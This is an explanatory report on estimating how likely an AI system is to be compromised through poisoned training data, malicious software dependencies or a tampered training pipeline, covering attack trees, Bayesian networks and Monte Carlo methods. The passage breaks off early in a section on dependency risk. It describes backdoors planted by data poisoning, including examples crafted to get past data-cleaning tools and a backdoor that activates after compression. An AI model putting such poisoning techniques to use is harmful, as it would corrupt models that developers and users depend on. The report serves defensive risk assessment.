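# Estimating the probability that an AI system is compromised through its data, software dependencies or training process

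## What does the probability of compromise measure?

A current AI system is software built around a model, which is a large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs through example data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs fit the examples. Before anyone uses the system, its makers have gathered data, installed software that other people wrote, trained the model on a cluster of machines and stored the resulting weights. An outsider may be able to interfere at any of these stages. A compromise happens when an attacker gains unauthorised influence over the system's behaviour, its code or its secrets, such as passwords and private data.

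People use "the probability of compromise" to mean two different things. A company setting its security budget needs the probability that a system will be compromised in the coming year, while a company about to install a model that someone else trained needs the probability that the model is already compromised. Treating these as one number causes a good deal of confusion.

### Three routes into a system

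In an invented example, a company trains a model on one dataset collected from the web, using 200 software packages and one training pipeline, which is the sequence of steps, machines and accounts that turns data into a stored model. Any probability given for this system is illustrative.

An AI system's training data come from people its developers don't know. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, sort the people who handle data into creators, hosts, aggregators and users. The aggregator of a web dataset decides what to include but need not store any of it, and a host may not know that its pages are included. Anyone who can edit those pages can attempt data poisoning, which means planting or altering training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The aim is often a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour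 that appears only when a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, is present. Cleaning the data offers some protection, but Hu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Supply Chain*, point out that attackers can target the cleaning itself. Some automatic selection tools favour examples for which existing models' predictions are uncertain, and an attacker can write poisoned examples with that property.

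Software is the second route. A dependency is a package that a system uses directly, or indirectly through another package, and most are indirect. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving users. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to 11,508 packages in all. For every line of code that an operator chooses, dependencies add nearly four that the operator did not choose. The example system's 200 dependencies are few by comparison. An attacker can take over the system that publishes a package and release an altered version, as happened to the AI library LiteLLM in 2026. An attacker can also register a package under a name that a programmer might type by mistake. In either case, the attacker's code then runs with whatever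 access the surrounding program has.

The third route is the training process and the files it produces. Scheduling software loads the data, sets the starting weights, runs the optimisation, saves intermediate copies of the model (checkpoints) and places one in a registry for users to download. Someone with a stolen account could change the settings, slip in data after the checks on it, or replace a checkpoint. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* (New Zealand's NCSC, 2026), issued jointly with agencies of seven other countries, distinguishes two attacks on the stored file: model poisoning, where the attacker alters the model so that it behaves differently, and a serialisation attack, where the attacker adds code that runs when a user loads the file. Hu and colleagues also cite work in which attackers hid a backdoor that became active only after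 the developer compressed the model.

A single attack can use more than one route. For example, an attacker may enter through a software package, steal a key and use it to replace the model file. Counting this attack under both software and training would make the total too high. A sensible way to avoid this is to assign each attack to the route that first gave the attacker access.

### Four things to fix

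A figure such as 1% means nothing until someone has fixed the event, the system, the attacker and the period.

A probability of compromise depends on the period it covers, which is easy to forget to state. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), the general method of the US standards institute, ties the likelihood that an attack begins to a specific time frame, such as the next six months or the time until a given milestone. A 1% annual chance of compromise comes to about 4.9% over five years if the years are independent. The probability also depends on the attacker, whom the guide describes by intent, capability and targeting. A thief who scans the internet for any careless company and an intelligence service that wants this particular model differ in how likely they are to try and to succeed, so an average over the two may not be accurate for either.

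The boundary of the system matters just as much. *SoK*, a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), defines the AI supply chain as everything needed to build, deploy and operate a system, including labelling pipelines, hardware, cloud providers and update channels. An analyst who uses that definition will report a higher probability than one who counts only the 200 packages, even though the danger is the same.

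The event needs the most careful definition, because people use "compromise" to mean at least three things: tampering with a component, a change in the system's behaviour, and harm. Each can occur without the others.

Tampering does not always change a model's behaviour. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor but 100 were not. An attacker who placed only 100 would have tampered with the dataset without creating a backdoor. Behaviour can also change for other reasons. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% over three months, and they attribute such shifts to providers silently updating their models. Tampering can also cause harm while the model works normally.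 According to the NCSC guidance, users who installed a compromised release of an AI library in 2024 unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency.

Under the definition given at the start, the 100 useless documents are not a compromise, because the attacker has gained no influence. A working backdoor is a compromise even if nobody ever uses the trigger, and so is the mining software, since the attacker controls code on the machine. An estimate of compromise does not include the harm that may follow, and the size of that harm depends largely on what the owner has connected the system to. Thapa and colleagues separate the ways an attacker gets into a system from the ways a failure then spreads. In their example, an assistant at an electricity grid operator consults a source that an attacker has corrupted, and it recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. Whether that does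 damage depends on a tired operator's judgement and on which other tools reuse the same information.

### Attempt, entry and effect

With the four things fixed, the usual way to build the number is to follow an attack forward:

P(compromise) = P(attempt) × P(entry given attempt) × P(effect given entry)

An attempt means that someone sets out to attack by a given route during the period. Entry means that the altered data, package or file gets into the system. Effect means that the attacker gains influence as a result. NIST's guide takes a similar approach, in which assessors estimate the likelihood that an attack begins and the likelihood that it leads to adverse impact, then combine the two. The guide does not specify how to combine them. Its second step also extends to harm, so following it exactly gives the probability of a harmful attack, which is slightly different from the probability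 of compromise.

Consider an illustrative group of 1,000 companies with systems like the example. Over one year, attackers try to poison the data of 200 of them. The poisoned material reaches the training set at 20 of those 200 and produces a working backdoor at 10 of the 20. The probability of a working backdoor is therefore 10 in 1,000, or 1% (0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.01).

That 1% is a base rate, which is how often an event happens in a defined population over a defined period. A conditional probability is the same kind of proportion within a narrower group. Among the 20 companies where the attacker got in, the chance of a backdoor is 10 in 20, or 50%. Independence is the assumption that one compromise does not change the chance of another. Suppose altered software packages also compromise 10 of the 1,000 companies. If the two routes are independent, the expected number of companies hit by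 both is 0.1, and about 20 suffer at least one compromise. If one stolen password opens both routes, the same 10 companies may suffer both, leaving the other 990 untouched.

The steps in the chain do not need to be independent, because the product is exact as long as each term is conditional on the step before. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the same principle with more steps. It divides an attack into the stages of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and multiplies the probabilities of success at each stage given success at the previous one.

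The chain does require its terms to fit together, but laboratory experiments mostly measure the last one. Souly and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can already modify a fixed number of training examples. Their attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack works, therefore measures effect given entry. A success rate of 90% in such an experiment would be compatible with a yearly probability of compromise of 50% or of one in a million, depending on the two terms that the experiment leaves out.

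Measurements of entry are rarer. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tracks comments posted on web pages through crawling and filtering, and estimates that an attempted injection has a 0.13% chance of ending up in the final training corpus. That is the chance for one page, while the backdoor experiments needed 250 documents, so the units must be matched before this estimate can be combined with the effect term. An attacker would have to try about 192,000 pages (250 / 0.0013) to get an average of 250 documents into the corpus, and would still have roughly an even chance of falling short. Trying around 230,000 pages would make reaching 250 nearly certain if each comment's fate were independent of the rest, but that is doubtful because one new filter against comment text could remove them all.

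Experiments of this kind do not give the first term, the probability that someone attempts the attack. Whether anyone will post 230,000 poisoned comments next year depends on people and their motives, so the evidence has to come from records of past attacks or the judgement of specialists. The term matters little when attempts are almost certain within the period. NIST's guide allows the analyst to consider their frequency instead, which is probably the better description of crude attacks on popular software. For a rare and deliberate attack on one company's model, the attempt term may well be the most uncertain number in the calculation.

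### Looking forward and looking back

The chain gives the probability that a system will be compromised in the next year. This differs from the probability that its model is compromised now, even for the same system and attacker. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction between incidence, the rate of new cases, and prevalence, the share of people who are ill today.

If the company has no plans to retrain the example system once training has finished, nobody can poison the data the model learned from, so the forward probability of compromise by that route is zero. The backward probability is still above zero because it covers the whole period when the data were being collected, and a backdoor planted then is still in the weights. With stolen passwords, by contrast, the attacker's influence may have ended when the company changed its keys, even if the theft is certain. The backward probability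 therefore depends on both how long the system was exposed and how long a compromise lasts.

The probability also depends on what the person estimating it has since learned. In the illustrative population of 1,000 companies, a manager who knows nothing specific about the model should say 1%. A manager who finds poisoned documents in the training set knows the company is one of the 20 with poisoned data and should say 50%. The direction of the condition also matters. If poisoned documents entered the training set, the chance of a backdoor is 50%, but if a backdoor was planted through the data, the chance that poisoned documents entered is 100%. Some risk models can handle only one direction. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses a network that gives the overall chance of a successful attack, but the paper states that the network cannot support arbitrary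 inferences, such as the chance of success at one stage given success at another. The network is therefore better suited to forward estimates than to investigating a suspect model.

### Maps of the AI supply chain

Before assigning probabilities, an analyst needs a list of what could be attacked, and several groups have drawn one up. Hu and colleagues worked backwards from the end user to the data provider and identified 12 risks. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) lists four components: libraries, datasets, models and applications. Sheh and Geappen use four categories: data, models, programs and infrastructure. They also list the roles people play in each, so that a user with little expertise knows whom to ask. Cesarano and Monperrus use three layers for data acquisition, training and inference (running the finished model), and a fourth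 for the infrastructure all three share. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) sorts 22 types of threat into four groups.

These schemes overlap a great deal, and their differences hardly matter for a checklist, but they do matter for estimating a probability. The NCSC guidance classifies data poisoning under data, while Cisco's framework classifies it under manipulation of the model. Someone who took a figure for "data" from one scheme and a figure for "model" from the other could count the same attack twice. A longer list also doesn't imply a greater danger, since dividing one threat into five leaves the total risk unchanged.

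Cesarano and Monperrus go furthest in distinguishing AI from ordinary software. They argue that AI systems fail silently. A mismatched software package usually produces an error message, whereas a model that has got worse keeps giving plausible answers. They also argue that training normally can't be verified the way ordinary software can. A sceptic can often check a program for tampering by rebuilding it from the published source code and comparing the result with the distributed file bit by bit. But two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines give different weights, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

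The cause is rounding. If a computer that keeps three significant digits starts from 1.00 and adds 0.004 twice, it rounds back to 1.00 each time. If it first adds the two small numbers to get 0.008 and then adds 1.00, it gets 1.01. Graphics processors split long sums among thousands of parallel units and combine the parts in varying orders, so the results can differ slightly, and these differences grow over millions of training steps.

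This is true of ordinary practice, but it is not a law. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a language model of 1.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) so that anyone can replay any step on a home computer and get identical bits. They distinguish determinism, where a computation repeats exactly on the same machine, from reproducibility, where it gives exactly the same result on different hardware. Reproducibility needs a fixed order for every sum, one convention for rounding and a random number generator that does not depend on how the machine divides its work. Training this way cost roughly five times as much as optimised training. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) also treats exact repetition as a solvable engineering problem. It cites work on running models in which engineers got identical outputs 1,000 times in a row, and a second team later cut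 the loss of speed from about 62% to about 34%.

Cesarano and Monperrus are too pessimistic to rule out checking a trained model by repeating its training run, though they are right about nearly every model in use. Repeating the run can show that a developer trained on the published data and nothing else, which would expose a secret addition. It can't expose poison that was in the published data all along, because the repeated run would reproduce the backdoor.

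A model can also have more than one parent, because developers can merge several models into one or train a small model to imitate a large one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced family trees through 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, by linking each adapted model to the one it started from. These trees show only part of a model's ancestry. In *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?*, Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026) used an AI agent to trace the ancestry of four openly documented releases through papers, code and dataset descriptions. Of the 1,654 verified links in the widest version of their graph, only 28 record that one model's weights came from another's. Another 350 record operations on training data, mostly by models that wrote, filtered or transformed it.

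In one case traced by Adhikesaven and colleagues, the description of SmolLM3 lists a dataset of mathematical web pages among the model's sources. A classifier chose those pages, and it was trained on ratings produced by one of Meta's Llama models. That Llama model is therefore an indirect ancestor of SmolLM3, but SmolLM3's description does not mention Llama as a source. Chains like this had as many as eight links, and between 75% and 82% of the links led outside the developer's organisation. The developers did not know about some of them. Because the researchers could trace only documented links, the true numbers are probably higher.

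This makes it hard to define "the system" precisely enough to assign it a probability of compromise. A package manager can list the invented company's 200 dependencies, but the company's one dataset may have been processed by a dozen models that nobody there could name. Treating the dataset as a single component therefore involves an assumption about all of those models.

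## How are estimates for many components combined?

Multiplying the chances of attempt, entry and effect gives the probability that one kind of attack compromises one part of a system. The owner usually wants the probability for the whole system, which may have hundreds of parts, and any of them could let an attacker in. The usual method is to calculate the probability that no part is compromised during the period and subtract it from one.

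### At least one compromise

If a software package has a 0.1% chance of compromise in a year, it has a 99.9% chance of escaping. If a second package has the same chance and the two are independent, both escape with probability 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8%. Each further package contributes another factor. Writing p₁, p₂ and so on for the separate chances of compromise, the chance of at least one compromise among n components is

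P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

or P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ) for short, where ∏ means "multiply together for every component".

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the example system's 200 dependencies has a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, the data has a 2% chance and the training process has a 1% chance. The probability that no dependency is compromised is 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.8186, so the chance that at least one is compromised is 18.1%. Including the data and the training process raises this to 1 − 0.8186 × 0.98 × 0.99, or 20.6%. Adding the 202 probabilities would give 23%, which is too high because it counts a year with two compromises twice, but the sum is a useful upper limit when independence is in doubt.

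| Change to the illustrative inputs | Chance of at least one compromise |
|---|---|
| No change | 20.6% |
| Training process at 2% instead of 1% | 21.4% |
| Data at 4% instead of 2% | 22.2% |
| Each dependency at 0.2% instead of 0.1% | 35.0% |
| Each dependency at 0.01% | 4.9% |
| Each dependency at 1% | 87.0% |

The packages account for most of the total, even though each one is much safer than the dataset. Removing all the risk from the data would only lower the total to 19.0%, while removing it from the packages would lower it to 3.0%. The probability for a single package is hard to estimate from experience. A company that has used 200 packages for five years has 1,000 package-years of history. Its chance of seeing no compromises in that time is 37% if the true annual rate is 0.1% per package and 90% if it is 0.01%, so a clean record is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

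How the risk is spread among the packages hardly affects the chance that at least one is compromised. Suppose that 190 packages have a 0.01% chance each and the other ten have a 1.81% chance each, which leaves the average at 0.1%. The combined chance is then 18.3% instead of 18.1%. But the company's best course of action is very different, because ten packages now account for nine tenths of the risk.

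The formula also helps catch implausible inputs. If each package had a 0.1% annual chance of compromise, an operator running all 11,508 packages in Cesarano and Monperrus's reference stack would have a 99.999% chance of at least one compromise per year. Unless nearly every such operator is compromised each year, either the packages are not independent because compromises come in clusters, or 0.1% is too high for a typical package.

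### Attack trees

The formula treats each component as a complete way in, but many attacks need several things to go right. An attack tree is a diagram with the attacker's goal at the top and the conditions for reaching it below, each of which may have further conditions of its own. At an AND node the attacker needs every condition below it, and at an OR node any one of them is enough. If the conditions are independent, the formulas are

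AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The sum for the example system is therefore an attack tree with one large OR node.

Suppose a tree has both kinds of node, and the attacker's goal is to put a backdoor in the example system's model. The attacker could poison the data, with an illustrative chance of 2%, or replace the model file, which requires both stealing the password to the storage server (4%) and getting past the check on the file's signature (25%). The AND node gives 0.04 × 0.25 = 1%, and the OR node at the top gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or just under 3%. If having the password makes the signature check easier to defeat, the 25% must be the chance of defeating it once the password has been stolen.

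An alternative to the OR formula is to take the highest of the individual probabilities. *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks* (Yamaguchi and Aoki, 2023) uses this approach for attacks that fool a finished image classifier with a crafted input, such as a stop sign with stickers on it. It applies where an attacker has several methods of making the input, on the assumption that the attacker picks the most successful one. If two methods work 60% and 50% of the time, this gives 60%, while the OR formula gives 80%. The 80% figure is right if the attacker tries both methods and their failures are unrelated, and the 60% figure is right if the attacker gets a single try. For 200 packages with many unrelated attackers, the OR formula seems more suitable.

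*An Approach to Generate Attack Graphs* (2026) applies both formulas to the control system of a water treatment plant. It takes the probability of each step from the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that exploitation of a known vulnerability will be observed within 30 days. A path succeeds if all its steps do, and the attacker reaches the target if at least one path succeeds. Several network devices came out as almost certain to be compromised, because many high-probability paths lead to them. Such figures can be misleading because paths through one network usually share steps.

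### Counting one event twice

Suppose, again for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an attacker steals an engineer's password this year. With the password, the attacker can try two routes, one through the company's packages and one through its training cluster, and each succeeds half the time. In a tree with a separate branch for each route, each branch has a probability of 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, and the OR formula combines them to give 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%.

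The correct answer is 7.5%. Among 1,000 such companies, attackers steal the password at 100. Both routes fail at 25 of these, so 75 are compromised. The tree is wrong because it counts one theft as two independent events, so a company that escapes the theft in one branch can still suffer it in the other. The error grows with the number of routes. With 20 routes the tree gives 64%, but the true probability can't exceed the 10% chance of theft, because no attack can succeed without it.

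At an AND node, the error makes the estimate too low instead of too high. If the attacker needed both routes to succeed, the tree would give 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, but the correct figure is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5%, ten times as high. This is arguably the more dangerous mistake, since AND nodes often represent layers of defence.

Matthews, Mace and colleagues (2020), in *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs*, found the error in a standard example of a small company network with a web server, some workstations and a database. The simple formulas treated two earlier steps as independent, although both followed from the same starting point. For one point in the network, these formulas gave a probability of 0.7795, while an exact calculation gave 0.7104.

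Engineers knew of this problem from the study of equipment failures, and *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) notes that security researchers later rediscovered it. Working upwards from the bottom of a tree fails when two branches share a part. The paper instead uses a binary decision diagram, which turns the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions, with only one question about each event. In the password example, the first question is whether the theft happened. If it did not (90%), there is no compromise. If it did, the next question is whether the first route worked, and the second route matters only if the first failed. The probability of compromise is therefore 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 7.5%.

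### Attack graphs and Bayesian networks

A more natural fix is to draw the theft once, with two arrows leading from it. Because the paths meet again further on, the diagram is an attack graph rather than a tree. An attack graph shows the steps by which an attacker can move from first access to a goal. *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (Wachter, 2023) dates such diagrams to the 1990s and compares 70 varieties. *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011), a report for NIST, passes the likelihood of attack along the arrows to measure the security of a whole company network.

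Some attack graphs have one node for each possible state of the whole network. These quickly become unmanageable, because 20 machines that are each either safe or compromised have about a million joint states. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) uses a smaller kind with one node for each condition, such as control of a server. Using the smaller graph requires assuming that attackers never lose access once they have it. That is reasonable for a single break-in, but less so over a year in which the company changes its passwords.

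A Bayesian network adds probabilities to the graph. Each node is an event with a conditional probability table, which lists the event's probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that lead directly to it (its parents). The probability of any particular set of outcomes for all the events is the product of one entry from each table.

A small machine-learning example has three nodes, one for each step of an attack. An attacker may gain access to a company's feature store, a database of processed data used to train its models, may then poison the data, and may thereby produce a working backdoor. The probabilities are illustrative.

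| Event | Given that | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the feature store | – | 0.1 |
| Poisoning | the attacker has access | 0.5 |
| Poisoning | the attacker has no access | 0 |
| Working backdoor | the data are poisoned | 0.6 |
| Working backdoor | the data are not poisoned | 0 |

The chance of a working backdoor is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3%. The two zeros in the table are also assumptions, and one of them is doubtful. If the feature store takes in web pages, an attacker can poison it without breaking in. Changing the probability of poisoning without access from zero to 1% raises the chance of poisoning from 5% to 5.9% (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) and the chance of a backdoor to 3.5%. The company can also use a network with complete tables to infer causes from effects. If it finds poison in the store, the chance that the attacker had broken in is 0.05 / 0.059, or about 85%.

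The stolen password needs no special treatment in such a network, where the theft is one node with two arrows leaving it. The calculation averages the cases with and without a theft, weighted by their probabilities: 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0 = 7.5%.

The attempt to attack is often a shared parent too. Muñoz-González and colleagues set the probability of the attacker's starting node to 1, so their results assume that someone attacks. To get a yearly probability, an analyst has to multiply the result for the whole graph once by the probability of an attempt that year. Multiplying each path separately would repeat the mistake with the password, because it would treat one attempt as several independent ones. They also leave out insiders, unknown vulnerabilities and attacks that deceive people, and treat all attackers as equally skilled. An analyst applying their model to a training pipeline would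 therefore need to add attacks such as stealing an engineer's password with a fake login page.

A conditional probability table doubles in size with each added parent, so a node with two parents needs four rows and a node with ten needs 1,024. If all 200 dependencies led directly to one node for "system compromised", its table would have about 10⁶⁰ rows. Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid this with a rule called noisy-OR, which applies the "at least one" formula to whichever parents have occurred. It needs only one number per parent because it assumes each parent has its own separate chance of causing the event.

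That again assumes independence, on a smaller scale. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, finds that most current models assume independent inputs and calls this "rarely justified". It explains that the assumption persists because the number of possible relationships grows quickly as inputs are added. Five inputs have ten pairs that might be related, ten inputs have 45, and the example system's 202 components have 20,301. Nobody could estimate that many relationships, so the practical choice is to look for a few shared parents that account for most of them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses the ability of the attacker's AI model as a shared parent. The paper's probabilities for the steps of an attack depend on the model's score on a test of hacking skill, so a better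 model raises several of them together.

### When the arrows form a circle

Attack graphs can also contain cycles, where the arrows lead back to their starting point. For example, a malicious package might steal an engineer's password, which the attacker could then use to publish another malicious package. A standard Bayesian network can't contain a cycle, because the probability of each event in the cycle would depend on itself.

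Deleting one of the arrows in the cycle loses real attacks if there is more than one way into the cycle, even though an attacker gains nothing by returning to a place already under control. An attacker who starts with a malicious package needs the arrow from package to password, while one who starts by stealing a password needs the reverse arrow. Matthews and colleagues generated attack graphs from three realistic test networks of 10 to 15 machines, and all three contained cycles.

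Their solution treats the graph as an electrical circuit. It first draws at random, once, which steps would work if the attacker tried them. It then switches on every node the attacker can reach from the start, and every node reachable from those, until nothing changes. Nodes never switch off, so the process must end, and going around a cycle adds nothing. The probability that the attacker reaches a node is the total probability of the draws in which that node ends up on.

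Checking every draw would take too long on a large graph, so Matthews and colleagues use a faster approximation that traces the paths to each node without letting any earlier node contribute twice. On small graphs without cycles, its average error against their exact method was 0.011. The exact method does not work on graphs with cycles, so they could not make the same comparison there, but the approximation matched an earlier answer on one published example with a cycle. It took about two and a half hours on a graph of 15,000 nodes with cycles throughout.

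### Exact and approximate calculation

Calculating probabilities in a large Bayesian network can be slow, even if the network has no cycles. The obvious method is to list the probability of every combination of events and add up the ones of interest. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that for 40 nodes this list would take up 8,192 gigabytes of memory.

Variable elimination is an exact method that avoids listing every combination of events. It takes one event at a time, combines only the tables that include it, adds up the cases where it happens and where it does not, and uses the smaller result in the next step. In their example with seven nodes, the largest table has 16 entries instead of 128, and a better order of elimination reduces this to eight. A related method, the junction tree, groups events into clusters and stores the intermediate results, so the program need not start again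 for every node. The general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method, including these two, solves all large cases efficiently. A later paper, *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016), puts the practical limit of exact methods at around 100 to 1,000 nodes, especially for graphs with many connections.

That paper tests loopy belief propagation, an approximate method in which neighbouring nodes repeatedly exchange provisional probabilities until the values settle. Its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, and its root-mean-square error was below 0.03. The paper argues that this is accurate enough, because administrators mostly want to rank threats and the inputs are rough.

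This is convincing for ranking, but less so for estimating the probability of compromise. In the feature-store case the estimate is only 0.03, so an error of that size could double it or reduce it to zero. An analyst who needs the absolute probability of a rare event should use an exact method where possible. This is easy for the example system, because its 202 components form one simple OR node.

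### Inputs that are ranges

Analysts can rarely justify a single figure for the risk of a package, and might say only that it lies between 0.01% and 1%. Monte Carlo sampling is the usual way to carry such ranges through to the total. A program draws a random value from each input's range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of totals.

The result depends heavily on whether the program draws one value for all packages or a separate value for each. Suppose the yearly chance for a package in the example system is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%, with the data and the training process fixed at 2% and 1%. If the program draws one value per run for all 200 packages, a third of the runs give a total of 4.9%, a third give 20.6% and a third give 87.0%, for an average of 37%. If it draws a separate value for each package, the high and low values largely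 cancel out, and nine runs in ten give a total between about 49% and 58%, with an average of 54%.

Both procedures use the same range for every package, but they represent different kinds of uncertainty. Separate draws are right if packages actually vary across that range and the analyst knows how they are distributed. An analyst who is unsure how dangerous packages are in general should use one draw for all of them, because separate draws would give a narrower range than the analyst's knowledge supports.

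Experts' estimates raise the same problem, because a pessimist tends to be pessimistic about every step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* therefore picks one expert at random for each run and takes all the inputs from that expert. Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. The program fits these answers with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that covers only values from 0 to 1. It treats the best guess as the curve's peak rather than its average, because research on expert judgement suggests that people tend to report the value they think most likely.

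Monte Carlo sampling can also simulate the attacks themselves. Repeating the circuit procedure with fresh random draws gives an estimate for any attack graph, including one with cycles. If the true probability is 3%, an estimate from 10,000 runs will usually be within about a third of a percentage point of it.

More runs reduce only this random error. They can't correct a bad range or add an attack that the analyst left out, which the model in effect gives a probability of zero. Jackson and colleagues report that many workshop participants doubted whether detailed models are worthwhile with the present data, because the extra detail can look like accuracy. They also suggest that many current models give lower bounds, since these models cover only some of the possible attacks. But an estimate is a lower bound only if the inputs for the included attacks are not too high, and the method doesn't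 guarantee that.

### An attack graph for machine learning

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to extend MulVAL, an established open-source attack-graph tool, to machine learning. MulVAL reads facts about a network, such as which machines can reach each other and which known flaws they have, and applies logical rules to find the paths to an attacker's goal. It treated a file of training data like any other file, so it could not represent how changing the file can change the behaviour of a model on another machine.

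Bitton and colleagues listed 15 assets of a typical production system, including the store of raw data, the feature store, the labelling process, the training component, the model file, the repository of finished models and the monitoring service. They described attackers by 11 kinds of access and nine kinds of knowledge. Separating access from knowledge is useful because an attacker may know which public dataset a company uses without being able to alter it. They then wrote each attack as a rule with preconditions. For one type of poisoning, the attacker must be able to write to the training data and labels and have similar data on which to prepare the attack, and the company must keep retraining its model.

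They demonstrated the extension on an invented company network with a web server, a prediction service, a feature store and a training server that produces a new model every hour. MulVAL found two main attack paths. In one, the attacker poses as an ordinary customer and sends the prediction service crafted inputs until the model makes the desired mistake. This attacks a finished model, so it falls outside the three routes by which an attacker corrupts a system before use. In the other, the attacker takes over the web server through a software flaw, uses it to reach the feature store, and exploits a second flaw to alter the data there, which poisons the next model.

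For each attack path, Bitton and colleagues multiplied the likelihoods of the steps by a number for the impact. The attack through crafted inputs scored 0.6 × 0.33, or about 0.2. The poisoning path scored lower because it needs more steps: 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.1. They concluded that the company should deal with the crafted inputs first.

A score of 0.1 does not mean a 10% chance of poisoning, partly because it includes the impact. Without the impact, the poisoning path comes to 0.15, but that isn't a probability of compromise either. The values 0.71 and 0.61 come from version 2 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of software flaws. They are constants in the severity formula that stand for attacks of low and medium complexity, and they aren't based on counts of how often attacks succeed. They also don't refer to a particular period or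 attacker. Even an extremely rare step gets a likelihood of 0.35, the lowest value on the scale.

The ranking is also fragile. The paper's formula for attacks on the model assigns 0.35 to attacks that perform well and 0.71 to those that perform badly, while the demonstration uses 0.35 for an attack that performs badly. The formula is probably misprinted, since the demonstration's version makes more sense. But anyone who followed it as printed would get about 0.20 for both paths and have no reason to deal with the crafted inputs first.

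Bitton and colleagues also built a severity score for attacks on machine learning, with weights from eight experts. The experts compared attributes in pairs, for example judging whether it is harder for an attacker to get data similar to the training set or to manipulate what a sensor records. They had to revise their answers until these were consistent. Their agreement with one another was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is strong but means only that they weighted the attributes similarly. The score also mixes the difficulty of an attack with the harm it would do, and greater harm does not make an attack more likely to succeed.

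The experts gave poisoning attacks fairly low severity scores because they considered it difficult for an attacker to write to the training set. That may be a fair assumption for a company's internal database, but it is much less so for the example system, whose dataset comes from web pages that strangers can edit.

The extension is more useful for mapping attack paths than for estimating probabilities. It shows, without any numbers, that repairing either the web server or the feature store would break the poisoning path. *ATAG* (2025) extends this mapping to applications in which several AI agents pass work to one another. It adds rules to MulVAL so that a successful attack on one agent can be a precondition for an attack on the next. Writing such rules still takes substantial engineering work, according to *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting* (2026). *ThreatForest*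 (2026) uses AI agents to draw attack trees automatically. A conventional program then assigns each step a success probability based on features such as its category and depth in the tree.

Finding probabilities for an attack graph has proved harder than drawing the graph. Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that researchers use CVSS severity scores because they lack better indicators, and Matthews and colleagues, who use the same constants as Bitton and colleagues, call the approach "very abstract". *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis* (2026) still estimates attack probabilities from version 2 of CVSS, and *Host Attack Graph for Botnet Propagation* (2026) divides the severity score by ten, so that a flaw rated 8.8 gets an 88% chance of exploitation. Estimating the probability of compromise requires inputs from counts of attacks or from people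 whose forecasts have been checked.

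## How likely is a compromised software dependency?

An attacker can get into a system through a dependency by exploiting an accidental flaw in the package or by publishing a release of it that contains malicious code. The illustrative 0.1% annual chance per package in the previous section covered both, but they need separate estimates because how quickly a company updates affects them in opposite directions. Updating slowly leaves known flaws open for longer, whereas a company that installs every release within minutes is the most likely to pick up a malicious one.

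The evidence also differs. Daily scores are available for more than 300,000 entries in a public catalogue of known flaws. Evidence on malicious releases comes mainly from reports on single incidents, though some of these give times to the minute.

### Scores for known flaws

A vulnerability is an accidental flaw that an attacker can exploit, and the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known one an identifier. Attackers exploit only a small share of them. *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper (Mell and Spring, 2025), cites one study that found observed attacks on 5% of vulnerabilities and another that found companies fixed about 16% of theirs each month. Companies could therefore fix the exploited ones fairly easily if they knew which ones they were.

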